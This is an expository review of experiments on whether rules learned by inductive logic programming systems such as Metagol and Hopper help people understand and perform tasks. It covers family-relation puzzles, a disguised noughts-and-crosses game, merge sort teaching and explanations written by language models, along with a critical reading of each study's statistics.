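- A weak learner makes better predictions as it sees more data.
- A strong learner also states what it has learned in symbols.
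- An ultra-strong learner also teaches it to people, who then do better than people who studied the data alone.

ILP systems are strong learners by design. Whether one is also ultra-strong, the third level, depends on the people who read its rules. As *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) points out, this makes explanation an empirical question.

For thirty years nobody ran the experiment, partly because nobody had defined comprehension in a way that one could measure. Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues (2018), in *Ultra-Strong Machine Learning*, borrowed a definition from school reading tests, in which pupils read a passage and answer questions about it. The comprehensibility of a program is the average accuracy with which people classify new cases after studying the program briefly and putting it away. Ai, Muggleton and colleagues (2020), in *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine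 Learning*, built a measure of teaching on this:

explanatory effect = mean score of people shown the explanation − mean score of people who learned from examples alone.

An explanation is beneficial if the difference is positive and too large to attribute to chance, and harmful if the difference is negative.

### A rule that people could use but not find

Muggleton and colleagues took the relation "grandparent", replaced every name in the family tree with a meaningless one, and presented the result as a made-up chemistry problem about a relation called "exothermic". Metagol learned the rules from a few examples. The participants were 43 cognitive science students who knew Prolog and logic.

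One group of 22 students first tried to work out the rules from the same examples. Thirteen wrote something down, and one got the rules right. The other 21 answered an average of 1.76 out of 7 test questions correctly. After they had seen Metagol's rules, their average rose to 5.24. Practice might explain part of that rise, but a second group of 21, who received the rules without trying to find them first, averaged 4.33.

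The analysis left out the one student who found the rules. Including that student's full marks raises the unaided average to about 2.0, so the explanatory effect is about 2.3 questions, or a third of the test. This was the first demonstration of ultra-strong learning, but the conditions were favourable. The students could already read Prolog, and everybody knows the relation under its usual name.

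### Names matter, and length is a poor guide

Learned programs often contain invented predicates with names like `inv1`. In a separate experiment, Muggleton and colleagues gave 78 students programs for four family relations, each under the name `p`. Some students saw `father` and `mother` in the rules, and others saw `q1` and `q2`. Each student also saw two of the four programs in a version with an invented predicate, `p1`, which means "parent". For "great-grandparent" the main rule of that version, with other variable names, is

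```
p(A, D) :- p1(A, B), p1(B, C), p1(C, D).
```

Two more rules define `p1`, one for fathers and one for mothers. Without `p1`, the program needs eight rules, one for each combination of mothers and fathers. The students answered seven questions about each program and tried to give `p` an ordinary name.

| Relation | Literals without `p1` | Literals with `p1` | Score of students who named it correctly | Score of students who named it wrongly | Score of all students |
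|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grandfather | 6 | 7 | 6.68 | 5.15 | 5.68 |
| Grandparent | 12 | 7 | 6.56 | 5.04 | 5.91 |
| Great-grandparent | 32 | 8 | 6.76 | 5.78 | 6.24 |
| Ancestor | 10 | 9 | 5.75 | 3.08 | 4.16 |

Students who named a program correctly scored 1.0 to 2.7 points higher than those who gave a wrong name. Naming may not have caused the higher scores, since a student who has understood a program will also find it easier to name. Asking students for the name before the questions did not help, but using familiar names such as `father` in the rules did.

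Readability is usually estimated by counting rules, literals and variables. Students had the highest average score on great-grandparent and the lowest on ancestor, even though great-grandparent without `p1` has more of all three (8 rules, 32 literals and 4 variables, compared with 4, 10 and 3 for ancestor). The comparison is imperfect because the averages mix both versions of each program, and ancestor always came last, when students may have been tired. Still, a plausible reason for the result is that the definition of "ancestor" is recursive. A reader has to go through the whole definition again each time the recursive condition comes up, but that condition is counted as a single literal like any other.

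Making a program shorter did little by itself. The version of great-grandparent with 8 literals led to better answers only among students who saw meaningless names in the program and had to name the relation after answering the questions. They gained about 1.6 points, which was not significant at the usual threshold (p = 0.09). The grandfather scores are hard to interpret because, as printed in the paper, the version with `p1` covers a father's mother and misses a mother's father, so the two versions define different relations.

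Size also doesn't measure how the rules fit together. Muggleton and colleagues cite an experiment by Lakkaraju, Bach and Leskovec that compared decision lists, where a rule applies only if all earlier ones have failed, with decision sets, where each rule applies independently. People who read decision sets described the classes in their own words three times as accurately, and wrote shorter descriptions in less time.

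### Can language models supply the names?

Someone who knows the subject could rename predicates like `inv1` by hand, but such people are scarce and learned programs can be long. In *Predicate Renaming via Large Language Models*, Gentili, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) therefore ask language models to suggest names. In one of their examples, a program that predicts which professor advises which student contains the predicate `r_1_1`, which holds if the two have written a publication together within a project. A sensible name for it would be "collaborated on". After testing language models on hand-crafted rules, they concluded that the models have potential for this task.

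ADVENT, the system by Yu and colleagues, avoids the problem by having a language model name each predicate it invents. Their success rates measure how often the system recovered the correct rule, not whether the names helped a reader.

A good name also depends on who is reading. Muggleton and colleagues call a predicate "public" for a group of people if everyone in the group already knows it. `diazole` is public among chemists but almost nowhere else. A language model that names predicates would need information about its readers, and a plausible wrong name could be worse than `inv1`, because readers can at least see that they still have to work out what `inv1` means.

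### When an explanation does harm

Ai, Muggleton and colleagues suspected that some explanations make people worse at a task. They first tried noughts and crosses with three groups of people and found no consistent effect, partly because many of the adults already played well. They then disguised the game as the Island Game, in which two players take turns claiming nine territories on three islands. A player wins by holding a whole island or three territories with the same resource. The two games have exactly the same structure, but few people notice.

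MIPlain, a relative of Metagol, learned rules for winning in one, two or three moves. The rules use pairs, where a pair is two of the three territories needed for a win, with the third still free. Ninety people took part online. Everyone chose moves in 15 positions, trained on nine more with the answers shown, and then faced the original 15 again, rotated or flipped. One group also saw explanations in words and pictures during training. The main analysis covered 58 people with middling initial scores, 29 in each group.

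| Positions that a player can win in | What the learned rule recommends | Effect of the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| One move | Complete a set of three | None found |
| Two moves | Make two pairs while the opponent has none | Better scores (p = 0.028) |
| Three moves | Make one pair, let the opponent block it, and reach a position that wins in two | Worse scores (p = 0.005) |

Ai and colleagues explain this pattern by a "cognitive window" with two conditions.

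**An explanation does harm if the rules belong to a space of hypotheses too large for people to search.** Suppose a group can take in at most n rules, built from m templates and p predicates, with up to j conditions per rule. The limit for that group is

B = mⁿ × p^((1 + j)n).

The game has four templates, two predicates and up to two conditions per rule. From the strategies that people wrote down afterwards, Ai and colleagues estimated n, the number of rules, at two for the online participants and four for a small group of students. This gives limits of 4² × 2⁶ = 1,024 hypotheses for the online participants and 4⁴ × 2¹² = 1,048,576 for the students. The strategy for winning in three moves takes seven rules, which corresponds to about 34 billion hypotheses.

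**An explanation does not help if applying it takes at least as much mental work as solving the problem with basic knowledge.** Ai and colleagues estimate this work by counting the symbols a person must keep track of. A board counts as 10 symbols, one for the predicate and one for each of the nine cells. Working out a single move takes 34 symbols, made up of 12 for the question, 21 for an answer that contains two boards, and 1 for the result "true". For a win in two moves, a player who counts pairs doesn't have to go through the opponent's replies. A win in one move involves no replies, so the explanation cannot help.

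The window fits the results, but Ai and colleagues estimated n from people in the same study, so the window has not yet predicted any new results. The evidence for the students' limit is especially thin, because only 13 students took part and the comparison of their scores included just seven with explanations and two without. Still, the harm in three-move positions is a reason to be cautious about rules of thumb. An early ILP program for chess endgames allowed about seven rules per definition, based on a well-known estimate of how many items fit into short-term memory, but seven rules were already too many in Ai and colleagues' study.

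### Teaching the parts first

If a long strategy overwhelms people, it may help to teach it in pieces. *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching* (Ai, Langer and colleagues, 2022) tested this with merge sort, which sorts a list by repeatedly merging short sorted lists into longer ones. Participants sorted fruits by weight, using a balance that compared two at a time. Half learned to merge before learning to sort, and half did the reverse. Within each half, some people also saw explanations of merging based on rules that a version of Metagol had learned.

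The analysis included 79 of the 124 recruits, in groups of 19 or 20. These were the people whose scores on a reasoning test were close to the average. An answer's score depended on how closely its order matched the correct one. For example, the sequence 1, 2, 6, 3, 4, 5 earned 0.66 out of 1.

People who learned merging first were significantly better at sorting (p = 0.001). The explanations had no significant effect on merging or sorting, whichever people learned first. Ai and colleagues had expected this for merging, because the learned rules were no easier to carry out than the obvious method.

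The effect of order might instead be due to recent practice. Everyone took the sorting test last, so those who learned merging first had practised sorting more recently. Ai and colleagues acknowledge that they could not fully rule out such effects.

Ai and colleagues also compared people's weighings with known sorting algorithms. Of the 20 people who learned merging first with explanations, 7 used something like quicksort, an efficient method, in training, and 13 did in the test. Those 13 answers scored 0.83 on average, and the group's other answers scored 0.73. Ai and colleagues take this as a sign that explanations help people adopt better strategies. However, in the group that learned merging first without explanations, the number using something like merge sort rose from 2 to 9, and those answers scored 0.87. Ai and colleagues also tested several algorithms in each group and reported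 the most striking change, which makes a chance finding more likely.

### Explanations written by language models

In all these trials, researchers had translated the learned rules into explanations by hand or shown them unchanged. *Ultra Strong Machine Learning* (Ai, Langer and colleagues, 2025) used language models to translate them instead. The task was to find the one faulty gate in an electrical circuit. Supplying power at a point in the circuit and checking whether the bulb lights up shows which side of that point the fault is on. The best test splits the gates that could be faulty in half. With eight such gates, a split of four and four yields 1 bit of information, while a split of one and seven yields 0.54 bits.

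Hopper, an ILP system that builds on Popper's method, learned this strategy as a series of five short programs. Two language models for code then described the programs in plain English, and a third model combined the descriptions into one explanation. Three models scored the resulting explanations and rated them above the hand-made templates from the game and sorting studies. Human experts checked the top-scoring quarter and chose one explanation for each of three lessons.

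Ai and colleagues recruited 150 people and excluded six who were very slow. Of the remaining 144, 40 learned from examples with feedback, 62 also saw the generated explanations, and 42 saw short explanations by experts instead. Everyone then chose tests in five problems about circuits, five about blocked water pipes and five about finding a number in an ordered list. The same halving strategy works in all three domains.

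The pre-registered analysis found no significant difference between the three groups in any domain (p = 0.32 for circuits, 0.85 for pipes and 0.41 for lists). The explanations may still have helped. With groups of 40 and 62, a standard comparison has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.57 standard deviations, and it would often miss a smaller one.

Ai and colleagues then looked for effects in subgroups. Among the 56 people who did well on their first problem, those given expert explanations beat both other groups on circuits by about one standard deviation (p = 0.046 against examples alone, p = 0.038 against generated explanations). The generated explanations still made no difference. This result is exploratory and deserves much less weight, because the 56 people were selected by their performance on a single problem and split among three groups. Similar effects appeared on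 lists and pipes only after the subgroups were narrowed further, to slow readers for lists and to quick readers on difficult problems for pipes.

The texts still differ greatly in length and wording. The expert explanation for the last lesson describes, in 38 words, comparing the two groups each test creates and picking the test whose smaller group is largest. The generated one is more than 300 words long and introduces a "Test Point Evaluator", a "Circuit Divider", a "Group Size Calculator" and an "Optimal Test Finder". Ai and colleagues suggest that such explanations require more effort from readers than the problem itself, as the cognitive window would predict.

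The generated text may have a fault besides its length. In the lesson on dividing the gates, the expert text groups the gates whose every outgoing cable leads to the test point, while the generated text groups the gates that get their power only from the test point. Both give the same split in a circuit with a single path. But suppose a gate feeds both the test point and a bypass around it, and the bulb lights up during the test. That gate must be working, since the bypass depends on it too. The expert text rules it out as faulty, but the generated text, read literally, does not. The learned predicate is named `exclusively_powers`, and a model could easily have reversed its direction.

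The judges were unreliable on such points. The three models gave scores of 8, 6 and 9 to an explanation that misdescribed how a test divides the circuit. They also marked down the hand-made game explanations, which had measurably helped people win in two moves. All the language models in the study date from 2025 or earlier. Newer ones may well write shorter and more accurate explanations, but another model's ratings would not establish whether people learn more from them.

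### Doing the task and judging the model

These trials measure whether people get better at a task, but a doctor or chemist who reviews a model's decisions has to notice when the model is wrong.

When a rule is faulty, someone can understand it and still classify examples wrongly. Popper's smallest rule for primary alcohols doesn't require a carbon atom, so someone who learned it perfectly would call hydroxylamine a primary alcohol, just as the model does, and see nothing wrong. The explanation might even count as harmful if scored against the correct labels, although it taught exactly how the model decides. The trials avoided this problem because the rules they taught were correct.

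Poor performance doesn't show that someone can't judge a decision, either. The definition of comprehensibility requires people to work from memory, while a reviewer can keep the explanation on the screen. The experiment with family relations did, however, show the program again next to the questions. Checking is also often easier than solving. A person who can't find the best test in a circuit may still be able to confirm that a proposed test leaves four gates on each side.

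A clear explanation could also make reviewers less careful. Ai and colleagues cite research in which people relied too heavily on an intelligent system even when its explanations were inaccurate. To find out whether logic rules have this effect, researchers would have to show participants both right and wrong decisions, give only some of them the proof, and count the errors they catch and the correct decisions they reject. None of the four studies did this.
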